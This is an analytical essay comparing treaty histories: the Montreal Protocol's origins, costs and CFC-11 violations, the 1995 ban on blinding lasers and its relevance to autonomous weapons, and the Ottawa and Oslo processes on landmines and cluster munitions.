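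DuPont had little to lose. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and the price of CFCs, after inflation, had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont's CFC sales of about $600 million a year were only some 2 per cent of the company's total. It could expect better margins on substitutes, because few competitors had the money and chemical expertise to make them.

A global rule suited DuPont better than an American one. If the United States alone had restricted CFCs, foreign producers could have kept selling the cheap product, as they had after 1978, when American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. The company also expected an international compromise to be milder than what the EPA might impose alone. It wanted 20 to 30 years to make the change, while the EPA was pressing for ten.

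Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the main British producer, would have lost a large part of its sales under an aerosol ban because its European customers still used CFCs in spray cans. The same ban would have cost DuPont nothing. CFC exports also earned Britain foreign currency, and the British government listened closely to ICI. British ministers had a scientific argument too, since the evidence for serious ozone loss had weakened in the early 1980s.

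CFC producers did not necessarily support a ban just because users had cheap substitutes. In 1987, cosmetic and convenience aerosols still accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they do. Europe could have replaced the chemicals in its aerosols with propellants that Americans had been using for a decade.

European officials suspected that American firms had secretly developed substitutes. There is little evidence for this, as DuPont had only just restarted its research. After the treaty, ICI and the French producer Atochem also began competing to develop new chemicals, and by 1990 ICI saw the ban as a commercial opportunity too. Falkner notes that ICI then moved faster than DuPont towards chlorine-free refrigerants. European governments other than France began to demand earlier limits on the chlorine-based substitutes in which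 DuPont had invested, nearly reversing the earlier positions of Europe and the United States.

### What Washington expected to gain

In the first half of 1987, the Reagan administration was divided over CFCs. The EPA wanted deep cuts, but the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews the cost of regulation, did not. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers then helped settle the argument by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, by both the EPA's and the industry's cost estimates.

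The EPA reached a similar conclusion in its own analysis. The figures below, which Sunstein takes from Barrett, cover only the costs and benefits to the United States.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits (billions of 1985 dollars) | none | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs (billions of 1985 dollars) | none | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits (billions of 1985 dollars) | none | 1,352 | 3,554 |
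| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these numbers, each dollar spent would bring about $65 in benefits if the United States acted alone and $170 if other countries joined. Barrett argues from this that rich countries would have wanted to act whatever others did. But the United States still needed a treaty because, as the last row shows, acting alone would delay the damage for some decades but prevent almost none of it by 2100, as production elsewhere would keep growing.

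Most of the benefits in the EPA's estimate came from a forecast that, without controls, ozone loss would cause more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165. Halving CFCs would reduce that to 200,000. Forecasts over 178 years are fragile, and the value of the benefits in today's money depends heavily on the discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits. The EPA chose a low rate. A 1997 Canadian study estimated that 333,500 skin cancer deaths would be avoided worldwide between 1987 and 2060, far fewer than the EPA's figure for one country. The gap must reflect different assumptions, the EPA's longer horizon or both. The Canadian study still put the world's net benefit at roughly $900 billion, against costs of $235 billion, so the case for the treaty does not depend on the EPA's highest estimates.

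### Trade, reporting and later cuts

The protocol's trade rules barred members from trading CFCs with non-members and provided for later restrictions on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Countries that stayed out in the hope of attracting factories therefore risked losing export sales. In Thailand, Andersen and colleagues report, members of the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection found that 80 to 90 per cent of the ozone-depleting solvents went into goods that multinational companies made for export.

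Developing countries had a strong objection to equal cuts. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90 per cent of its CFCs. The protocol therefore gave developing countries ten extra years, during which they could increase their use up to a limit. In 1990 richer members added a fund to pay the extra costs of switching, which helped bring in countries that would gain little directly from the ban.

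The treaty relies mainly on government reports to check compliance, and it gives no international body the power to inspect factories. Each member must send the secretariat annual figures for production, imports and exports of each controlled substance. A member's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, so nobody has to count the CFCs in individual refrigerators. This was practical because there were few producers, and their trade association had been collecting reliable production data for years.

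Members also made it easy to tighten the limits. They can adopt deeper cuts to a chemical the protocol already covers by a qualified majority if they cannot reach consensus, and the cuts bind every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state must ratify. In London in 1990, members replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. By 2016 they had adopted five amendments and six adjustments to the timetable. A state that would have rejected a total ban in 1987 could accept a partial one, and by the time members considered a full phase-out, its industry had begun to sell alternatives.

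### Which explanation fits the dates?

Maxwell and Briscoe give DuPont's commercial interest a leading role. Their evidence on its motives comes partly from DuPont officials, who denied that money had driven the 1988 decision, but the commercial logic is clear even without their admitting it. The timing is harder to explain. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, and DuPont had known of possible substitutes since then, yet it fought further regulation until 1986. Its commercial interest changed only once regulation seemed likely anyway. Congress later acted against that interest by taxing windfall profits on CFCs and limiting some of the substitutes DuPont had planned to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves conclude that political values, science and economic incentives were all necessary.

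Sunstein argues that the United States led because its own expected benefits far exceeded its costs. This explains why a conservative administration could support strict rules and why it wanted other countries to join. For the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the same kind of calculation showed the United States losing more than it gained. Sunstein's argument explains British resistance less well. Britain also stood to avoid many skin cancers, so its position makes sense only if ministers gave more weight to ICI's losses or did not believe the forecasts. Sunstein allows that European governments may have misjudged their own interests.

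Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, and Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, put more weight on science and diplomacy. Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) credits the size of the cut above all to a group of activist American officials, who held to an extreme opening position through months of opposition at home and abroad. Both also stress a 1986 international assessment, led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses.

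Benedick disagrees with Maxwell and Briscoe about the ozone hole. In *Ozone Diplomacy*, he recalled that the negotiators worked from global models and never discussed Antarctica, because scientists could not yet explain what was happening there. His account is good evidence of what the negotiators discussed, but weaker evidence of the outside pressure on their governments. The hole had been in the news for well over a year when the final talks began. By then it had revived the environmental campaign and made American regulation more likely, and it was the threat of regulation that led DuPont to change its position.

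The order of events suggests that several causes together broke the deadlock. Alarm had faded by 1980 without new evidence, and commercial interest had produced nothing without a threat of regulation. Between May 1985 and December 1986, the ozone hole was reported, the scientific assessment was published and DuPont changed its position. A treaty followed nine months later. With only one case, nobody can tell how much longer the deadlock would have lasted if any of the three had been missing.

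### Cheating and recovery

The most serious known breach came decades later. Reported production of CFC-11, once widely used in foam, had been close to zero since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions after 2012 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, which pointed to undeclared new production. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

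The Montreal Protocol's reporting system missed the breach, and scientists with no inspection powers found it by sampling the air. CFCs are unusually easy to detect this way because they have no natural source and mix through the whole atmosphere. Even so, about six years passed between the start of the increase in emissions and the publication of the finding, and the monitoring stations covered some regions much better than others.

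The ozone layer is recovering. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 scientific assessment projected a return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Single years can be misleading, since the 2025 hole was among the weakest since the early 1990s, while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes the 2026 hole to unusual weather and estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached in 2000.

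Factories can legally make some ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products, and more of these chemicals leak into the air than scientists had expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research in which these leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's full recovery by up to a decade. The next breach may also be harder to detect. According to Arete News, WMO warned in September 2026 that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery because the monitoring network is shrinking.

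## Case history: blinding lasers

No army had yet regularly used blinding lasers, so campaigners against them had almost no damage to show, whereas campaigners against CFCs could point to a hole in the ozone layer. A strong enough laser beam destroys part of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and doctors cannot repair it. Armies were already using lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and by the mid-1980s military journals were discussing portable lasers that could blind enemy soldiers.

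### Years of indifference

At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution declaring the use of laser weapons against people illegal because of the suffering they cause. A few states with an interest in such weapons objected, and according to Doswald-Beck, most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the subject at the UN General Assembly that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

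Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, dates Sweden's first proposal for a ban to 1973. If that date is right, the warning period was 25 years instead of 12, almost as long as for landmines.

After the 1986 conference the ICRC searched the specialist press for signs that anyone was developing the weapons. It found enough to convene four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. One group studied what battlefield lasers do to the eye. Another compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, participants disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding, but a large majority wanted a specific rule and suggested adding a protocol to the CCW.

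Many officials remained unconvinced. They accepted that armies should spare civilians but found it odd to limit the harm soldiers could do to each other in battle. Two common objections to weapons also did not apply to blinding lasers, since soldiers can aim them precisely and they do not kill.

The ICRC also had no suitable meeting at which to propose a ban. It drafted a resolution for the Red Cross conference due in late 1991, but the organisers suspended the conference, which did not take place until December 1995. A chance came in 1993, when France asked for a review of the CCW. Governments wanted the review to tighten the rules on landmines, and delegates could consider new protocols as well only because Sweden kept pressing for wording that allowed it. In August 1994 Sweden and the ICRC each submitted a draft ban on blinding with lasers. Twelve of the 13 countries that spoke approved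 of the idea.

### What changed in 1994 and 1995

In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page pamphlet called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* The cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The pamphlet linked lasers to the older taboo against poison gas, which is what Price calls grafting. Medical associations, organisations of blind people and veterans' groups joined the call for a ban.

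Blinding lasers drew modest public attention compared with the outcry over landmines. The European Parliament and the Organisation of African Unity both backed a laser ban, but in resolutions that also dealt with mines. In January 1995, when 25 countries spoke in favour of a protocol, the American delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

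Doswald-Beck thinks two products helped the campaign, because many ministries had assumed that blinding lasers were decades off, if they ever came. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among the main uses. The United States Army was meanwhile preparing to buy the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS). Its stated purpose was to disable optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

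That May, Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, many previously unknown to the public. It later reported that, by some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing without fully fielding a single system. The May disclosures prompted a high-level Pentagon review. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, urging him to prohibit deliberate blinding. Perry announced the policy change a month later, three weeks before the CCW conference opened in Vienna.

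A Pentagon official, Jan Lodal, said afterwards that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. This fits the theory that states give up only weapons of little value. But the armed forces evidently wanted portable lasers, though it is less clear that they wanted them for blinding people. Arkin reports that by 1992 the Army, the Marine Corps and US Special Operations Command had all drawn up requirements for small, light laser systems. The Army awarded the first LCMS production contract at about the time of Perry's announcement, paying $12 million for 20 lasers in a programme that it expected to cost $250 million. It cancelled the contract in October.

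Fear that the weapon would spread probably mattered too. The ICRC told delegates that a mass-produced blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* cites an ICRC expert meeting at which participants expected rich countries to keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. The paper argues that such reasoning helped persuade armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. The first LCMS units cost $600,000 each, so the forecast of cheap lasers was unproven. But Norinco was already looking for buyers, so American officials had reason to worry about their own troops. When the Pentagon cancelled LCMS, it said it hoped to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading.

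Because the CCW works by consensus, China could still have blocked a protocol after the American reversal. It had not yet taken a position, but its delegate agreed to negotiate on the second day in Vienna. The committee's chairman, Wolfgang Hoffmann of Germany, set aside only four half-days for lasers so that the conference could concentrate on mines. A few of the most interested states settled the hardest article among themselves and presented it as the only wording they could all accept. The conference adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995. The talks on mines, which had been the reason for the conference, broke down.

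### What Protocol IV forbids and permits

The protocol forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, or to transfer them to anyone. French delegates took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any blinding laser with a second function. The ICRC persuaded the conference to state that the ban covers a weapon even if blinding is only one of its combat functions. Austria pressed for the rule on transfers, arguing that a member might otherwise supply a country outside the treaty. According to *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996), no earlier agreement had outlawed both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon.

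| Activity | Position under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Using or transferring a laser designed to blind permanently | Forbidden |
| Making or storing such a laser | Permitted |
| Using a dazzler, which blinds temporarily | Permitted |
| Using a laser to measure distance or mark a target | Permitted, with feasible precautions against blinding |
| Blinding someone by accident while using a lawful laser | Not a breach |
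| Aiming a laser at cameras or electronic sensors | Permitted |
| Aiming a laser at a person looking through binoculars | Disputed |

Sweden and the ICRC wanted to prohibit the act of blinding as well as a type of weapon. Britain and the United States objected that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. The final text therefore puts the duty on governments, which must train their forces and take other practical steps to avoid blinding people.

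One clause in the ban excuses accidental blinding by lasers aimed at optical equipment. Campaigners called this a loophole. Doswald-Beck replies that a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars, so nobody could honestly call the injury accidental.

Delegates also struggled to define blindness. They settled on a serious and irreversible loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200, which means not seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 200. An eye specialist told them that this scale measures blurring and is a poor guide to laser damage. Some delegations still insisted on a number so they could determine whether a state had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed it.

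The Vienna negotiators kept the ban narrow, so armies still had legal alternatives to blinding lasers. They kept all their rangefinders and targeting lasers, and they could use dazzlers to stop an enemy from aiming, as American forces later did in Iraq. By contrast, chemical companies had to develop and test new compounds to replace many uses of CFCs.

A dazzler can be very similar to the blinding laser it replaces. Doswald-Beck points out that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. Human Rights Watch's *HRW questions US laser programs* (1998) warned that the Pentagon seemed to be modifying earlier blinding lasers for use as dazzlers, and called these potentially "blinding laser weapons in disguise". The ban was easy to accept partly because it left so much of the old capability in place. A ban on all lasers aimed at people, as Sweden and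 Switzerland had sought in 1986, would have required armies to give up more and probably taken longer to agree.

### Why the lack of inspections caused no delay

Protocol IV has no inspection system. Austria proposed a mild alternative, under which members would consult one another about problems in applying the rules. India strongly supported it, but delegates ran out of time.

The negotiators avoided a long argument over inspections by leaving out a ban on production, which would have needed them most. A ban on use is easier to police because doctors could examine victims' eye injuries.

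Cheating also offered little reward. A country that secretly built blinding lasers could injure enemy soldiers, but it would be unlikely to win a war it would otherwise have lost. Other members could therefore accept some risk of being deceived.

That risk was real, because breaches are hard to prove. The legal test depends on what a laser's makers designed it to do, which outsiders cannot tell from seeing the beam. Members were still able to agree on the ban quickly because they had little to lose if someone cheated.

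### Has the ban held?

Twenty-seven states had ratified the protocol by the time it took effect in 1998, according to the Acronym Institute. The United States was not yet among them, though President Clinton had promised to follow the rules. Crootof (2015) wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no member had violated the ban and no state had used such a weapon in armed conflict. Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that the ban had worked "remarkably well to date".

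Blinding lasers may have been used before the ban, despite claims that they never were. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* describes a declassified 1987 CIA report alleging that Soviet forces deliberately blinded people with lasers on at least two occasions. Ratnasabapathy (1995), *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, describes an American soldier who lost his sight in the 1991 Gulf War after a flash from an Iraqi bunker. The ICRC counted him among the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon, but an ordinary rangefinder might have caused the injury. Protocol IV still counts as a pre-emptive ban because any such use would have been isolated.

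More recent incidents have mostly involved Chinese forces. Militarnyi's *China “Attacked” German Military Aircraft With Laser* reports that lasers injured two American pilots near China's base in Djibouti in 2018. *Germany says China laser targeted aircraft during EU mission* (Burke, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Germany summoned the Chinese ambassador and accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German patrol aircraft over the Red Sea. The crew broke off their mission and returned to base. According to The Maritime Executive's *Before Houthi Attack, China's Navy Lasered a Surveillance Plane Off Yemen*, the beam probably dazzled the pilots briefly.

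If so, the incident was dangerous but did not break the protocol. Lowy Institute's *China's grey zone tactics* argues that using a naval laser in this way appears to violate the protocol, because China has been a member since 1998. But a violation would require evidence that the laser's makers had designed it to blind permanently. It is also unclear whether the protocol applied, because China and Germany were at peace. Austria had wanted the rules to apply in peacetime too, but the conference agreed to cover only armed conflicts, including civil wars.

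The ban on deliberate, permanent blinding therefore seems to have held, though it is uncertain how much of this is due to the protocol. Human Rights Watch suggests that the stigma the protocol created has restrained even countries that never joined, but armies with dazzlers and many other weapons may have had little wish to blind anyone.

### A precedent for autonomous weapons?

*Precedent for Preemption*, which Human Rights Watch published in 2015, presents the laser ban as a model for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. It argues that in both cases critics feared the weapons would spread to repressive governments and armed groups, and existing law was unclear. It also points out that Protocol IV did not hold back useful technology, since laser-guided weapons and laser eye surgery continued to develop.

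Responding to this paper, Crootof argues that the laser ban succeeded because it required little of states. They knew exactly what they were giving up, the weapon's effects were limited and predictable, and dazzlers could often do the same job. States may still use lasers to kill, a result she calls "morally bizarre". Autonomous weapons, by contrast, can react faster than any human and operate where no human could survive. Armies already use some of them, there is no agreement on which ones a ban should cover, and an outside observer can hardly tell whether a machine or a person chose the target.

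Human Rights Watch acknowledges that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but it thinks this difference makes a ban more urgent. Crootof replies that Human Rights Watch never considers how the difference affects states' willingness to give up the weapons. She has the better argument about how likely a ban is. But some of the advantages she lists were not there at the start. The effects of blinding lasers were well understood in 1995 because the ICRC had spent years studying them, and the line between banned and permitted lasers was clear because negotiators had worked on the wording. Campaigners could do similar work on autonomous weapons, though they could not make the weapons less useful.

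A 2025 article in *International Affairs* compares three attempts to regulate weapons before their widespread use. It accepts that such rules are hard to write and that states often reject them, but argues that early rules can be valuable even when they fail, because later negotiators build on them. After European states banned explosive bullets in 1868, Britain began making bullets that expanded inside the body, and maintained that these were lawful because they did not explode. Opponents at the 1899 Hague conference cited the language Britain had accepted in 1868, and by 1907 Britain had agreed to give up expanding bullets as well.

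Their example of an early failure is aerial bombing. In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but most of the major powers declined to renew it once aircraft looked useful. Rules drafted in 1923 never became a treaty, yet the League of Nations invoked them in the 1930s when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China. On this view, the deadlock over autonomous weapons does not rule out later controls. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the deadlock continued in November 2026, when a CCW conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

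The argument is hard to test, because nobody knows whether the later rules would have come anyway. It also gives little reason to expect a ban soon. States did not formally agree on rules for bombing targets on land until 1977, which was 78 years after the balloon ban and long after the air raids of two world wars.

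## Case history: landmines and cluster munitions

Just over two years after the Vienna talks on landmines broke down, 122 governments signed a treaty, negotiated outside those talks, that completely banned anti-personnel mines.

Cluster munitions harm civilians much as mines do. Many of the small explosives they scatter fail to go off on landing, lie in fields for years and then kill or maim whoever disturbs them. The 1974 proposals covered both weapons, but the cluster munitions ban came eleven years after the mine ban. Mines have hurt far more people, which may explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

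### How mines became a public issue

Armies traditionally laid mines to protect a position or to steer attackers into a field of fire, and most of the victims were soldiers. This changed with the Vietnam War, according to *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford, 2000). Since then, poorly trained forces in long civil wars have relied on mines because they are cheap, and have often laid them where civilians live.

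The CCW's 1980 protocol on mines placed only minor limits on their use, and interest then faded. Rutherford found that most of the literature on whether mines were lawful appeared after 1992, and that every government still considered them lawful in 1994.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992 and grew to more than 1,400 organisations in about 90 countries. Campaigners first used survivors' stories and startling statistics to persuade people to see mines as a humanitarian problem instead of a military one. They then worked to convince governments that mines had little military value compared with the damage they did.

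Estimates of the number of landmines were rough. When the campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1997, the Nobel committee said there were probably more than 100 million anti-personnel mines in the ground. The US State Department's 1998 estimate was 59 to 69 million. The problem was enormous even by the lower estimate, but the public may have heard much more about the higher one.

Rutherford concludes that the more attention campaigners attract to an issue, the sooner governments deal with it. He credits them with compressing negotiations that usually take decades into about fourteen months. A single success cannot establish that rule, and Rutherford also cites Mark Gwozdecky, a Canadian official, who pointed out that arms control negotiators had little else on their agenda at the time. The same campaign might have achieved less during the Cold War.

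### The protocol of 1996 and Canada's challenge

The CCW talks resumed in Geneva, and in May 1996 governments agreed on tighter limits for mines but not on a ban. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) cites a judgement that the new rules were "overly complex and insufficiently stringent". Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister at the time, later complained that the consensus rule had left the talks "held hostage to the position of the most recalcitrant members".

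In October 1996 Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa to plan another route. Full participants had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban. Fifty did, and another 24 sent observers, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). At the close, Axworthy challenged them all to return and sign a finished treaty before the end of 1997.

Canada and ten other governments, including Austria, Mexico, Norway and South Africa, led the work through meetings in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels. The final talks took 18 days in Oslo in September 1997. Only governments that had signed a declaration committing them to conclude a treaty that year could negotiate there, and the rest could attend as observers.

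In the Oslo negotiations, the United States sought a geographic exception, looser definitions and the right to attach reservations. It argued that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Under the CCW's consensus rule, it could have blocked the treaty until it got its exception. In Oslo a two-thirds majority could have outvoted it, so the other governments could refuse, though this meant that the United States would not join.

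The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances, and it allows no reservations. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten.

### How cluster munitions fell off the agenda

In 1974, at a conference updating the laws of war, Egypt, Mexico, Norway, Sudan, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia proposed bans on cluster munitions and on napalm, a thickened petrol that sticks to whatever it burns. By 1976 other governments were resisting a ban on cluster munitions, and the group turned to weapons that offered a better chance of agreement. Only Mexico was still asking for a cluster munitions ban at the preparatory meetings for the UN conference that produced the CCW. No working group dealt with cluster munitions, and no draft protocol on them reached the main conference. In October 1980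 governments restricted napalm and other incendiary weapons, but not cluster munitions.

The political scientist Elvira Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, tried to find out why. She chose these two weapons because they were alike in the ways other scholars usually emphasise. Both caused terrible wounds, armies used both on a massive scale in Vietnam, and the same governments discussed them in the same meetings. Something else should therefore explain the difference in outcome, and Rosert proposed salience.

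She measured it by coding articles in The New York Times and The Guardian from January 1945 to October 1980, and records from the ICRC, the UN General Assembly and the CCW negotiations. She also counted protests and other mobilising events, and statements that shamed someone for using, making or selling the weapons.

| Measure | Napalm compared with cluster munitions |
|---|---|
| Attention in the two newspapers | 7.3 times as much |
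| Mobilising events in the newspapers | 14 times as many |
| Shaming statements in the newspapers | 8 times as many |
| Attention in UN General Assembly debates | 20.6 times as much |

The order of events supports her argument that attention helped to produce protest. During the Korean War, daily military communiqués routinely mentioned napalm. About a year passed before newspapers carried any criticism of those using it, and almost two years before anyone mobilised against it. Then an article described a napalm victim's burns in detail, and readers were outraged to learn what the familiar word meant. When the United States entered the Vietnam War, opponents of the war could revive an issue that people already knew.

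Cluster munitions never became an issue the way napalm did. The newspapers did not mention them in connection with anti-war demonstrations. Attention peaked in 1978, when it emerged that Israel had used American-supplied cluster munitions against civilian targets in Lebanon, but nothing followed to sustain it. The weapon was also harder to picture. Newspapers described the fire and burns caused by napalm but rarely mentioned particular injuries from cluster munitions. Rosert quotes one remark that "people have this thing about being burned to death".

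By the time the CCW negotiations began, the protests had died down, but delegates still felt that the public expected them to act on napalm. One compared an agreement that left out napalm to a fire brigade that "had forgotten to bring the hose-pipe". The United States gave way in the final days, and the Soviet Union followed.

Rosert makes a good case that attention helped decide which weapons diplomats took up. She offers less evidence about why efforts to restrict cluster munitions failed once they were on the agenda. By her account, the sponsors gave up because other governments resisted, and attention within the talks then shifted further towards napalm, so low attention was partly a result of the failure. Heavy use in Vietnam also does not prove that armies valued napalm and cluster munitions equally, and the 1980 protocol restricted armies less than a ban would have, because they could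 still use napalm against troops. Landmines, which also received a protocol in 1980, would have been a useful third case, but Rosert did not measure how much attention they had.

She expects salience to matter most where people outside government press for a rule on ethical grounds and governments resist, but she does not claim that salience alone is enough.

### From the quiet decades to Oslo

Cluster munitions then went without rules of their own for more than two decades. *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, describes another explanation, which Rosert developed in her dissertation. A rule against one weapon can make a similar weapon seem acceptable, and she argues that the rules on napalm and landmines did this for cluster munitions. If she is right, the mine ban delayed the later treaty as well as providing the model for it.

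In 2003 CCW members adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war, which covered cleanup after a conflict but did not limit cluster munitions themselves. Campaign groups founded the Cluster Munition Coalition the same year. Israel used cluster munitions widely in Lebanon in the summer of 2006, and CCW members met for a review conference a few months later. Several members opposed a proposal to negotiate a protocol on cluster munitions, which was enough to defeat it. On the last day Norway announced that it would start talks outside the CCW.

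Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon also made the news in 1978, but the shock alone was evidently not enough to have a lasting effect. In 2006, a coalition was ready to exploit the attention, a conference was about to meet, and there was a recent treaty to copy.

Norway worked with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru on a treaty to ban cluster munitions. The group held its first meeting in Oslo in February 2007 and later ones in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. It wrote the drafts itself and revised them after each meeting. It avoided the common UN practice of putting every rival wording in brackets, which keeps the weakest options in the text. In Dublin, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May 2008. By 4 December, 94 had signed it, according to Corsi's *Towards Peace Through Legal Innovation*.

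| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the campaign coalition | 1992 | 2003 |
| CCW review ends without a ban | May 1996 | November 2006 |
| Adoption of the treaty | September 1997 | May 2008 |
| Time from the CCW failure to adoption | 16 months | 18 months |
| States in the final talks | about 120 | 107 |
| Deadline for destroying stocks | 4 years | 8 years |
| Deadline for clearing land | 10 years | 10 years |
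| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |

Each treaty came about five years after campaigners had formed a coalition and about a year and a half after the CCW had failed to produce a ban. The treaties were eleven years apart, as were the coalitions. The main question is therefore why campaigners organised against cluster munitions so late. Rosert's finding that advocates tend to take up issues already in the news would help explain the delay. But people may also form a coalition because a ban has begun to look achievable, so the matching intervals do not show that a campaign begun in 1992 would have led to a ban on cluster munitions by 1997.

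### Speed at the price of absent powers

Human Rights Watch belongs to both campaigns and wants governments to use the same method for autonomous weapons. It attributes the speed of the Ottawa and Oslo talks partly to requiring governments to commit to a ban before joining, which let them work on the details instead of arguing about whether to have one. Public deadlines discouraged delay, and survivors, mine-clearance experts and campaigners attended throughout. Both conferences allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. Neither ever took such a vote, but the rule still mattered because governments that could be outvoted had a reason to compromise, whereas a veto would have let them wait.

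However, any group will agree quickly if it admits only those who already agree. Some governments prefer the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) because the major military powers belong to it. Russia and China stayed out of the negotiations on both landmines and cluster munitions, the United States joined only the landmine negotiations, and none of the three has joined either treaty.

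Human Rights Watch answers that any state willing to accept the common goal could have taken part. More than half of the countries with stocks of cluster munitions and two thirds of the producers and users did, although these fractions count countries rather than weapons. Human Rights Watch also argues, as it does for lasers, that the stigma affects states outside the treaty. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) likewise finds that the landmine and cluster munition efforts both set off rapid "norm cascades", in which many governments adopt a new standard in quick succession, despite American, Russian and Chinese opposition.

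The behaviour of countries outside the treaties gives this argument mixed support. For more than two decades the United States acted almost like a member of the Mine Ban Treaty. By Abramson's account, it made no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it offered some to Ukraine in 2024. Non-members have shown less restraint with cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any treaty member since 2008, but it reports that five non-members, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

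Human Rights Watch based its case for leaving consensus forums on three negotiations that all produced treaties, so these examples cannot show how often such efforts fail. The third negotiation, which produced the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, was even faster than the other two, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. Leaving a consensus forum therefore seems to speed up a treaty's adoption whatever the weapon, but to do little to persuade the states that have the weapon to join.

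Another concern, raised on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, is that armed forces may ignore a ban that goes well beyond what they consider appropriate, and that their disregard may spread to the rest of the laws of war. This would be hard to prove, but the risk is clearly greater with a treaty that many powerful armies reject than with one they helped to write.

### What armies kept and how others check

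Armies valued both weapons because a single cluster bomb covers a wide area and mines are a cheap way to slow an attacker. Rutherford lists doubtful military usefulness among the conditions that allow campaigners to win a ban, and observed in 2000 that most professional armies were using mines less. The campaign had been running for eight years by then, so stigma may have contributed to the decline as much as any weakness of the weapon.

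Both treaties left armies with alternatives. The Mine Ban Treaty bans mines that go off when a person steps on them, touches them or comes near. Members may keep anti-tank mines and explosives that a soldier sets off by command, but not anti-personnel mines that disable themselves after a set time, which the United States calls "non-persistent" and still wants to use.

Negotiators in Dublin were more accommodating towards advanced designs. They defined a cluster munition as a conventional weapon that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, and then listed what falls outside the definition. Under Article 2, a weapon is exempt if it meets all of these conditions:

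- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and attack a single target.
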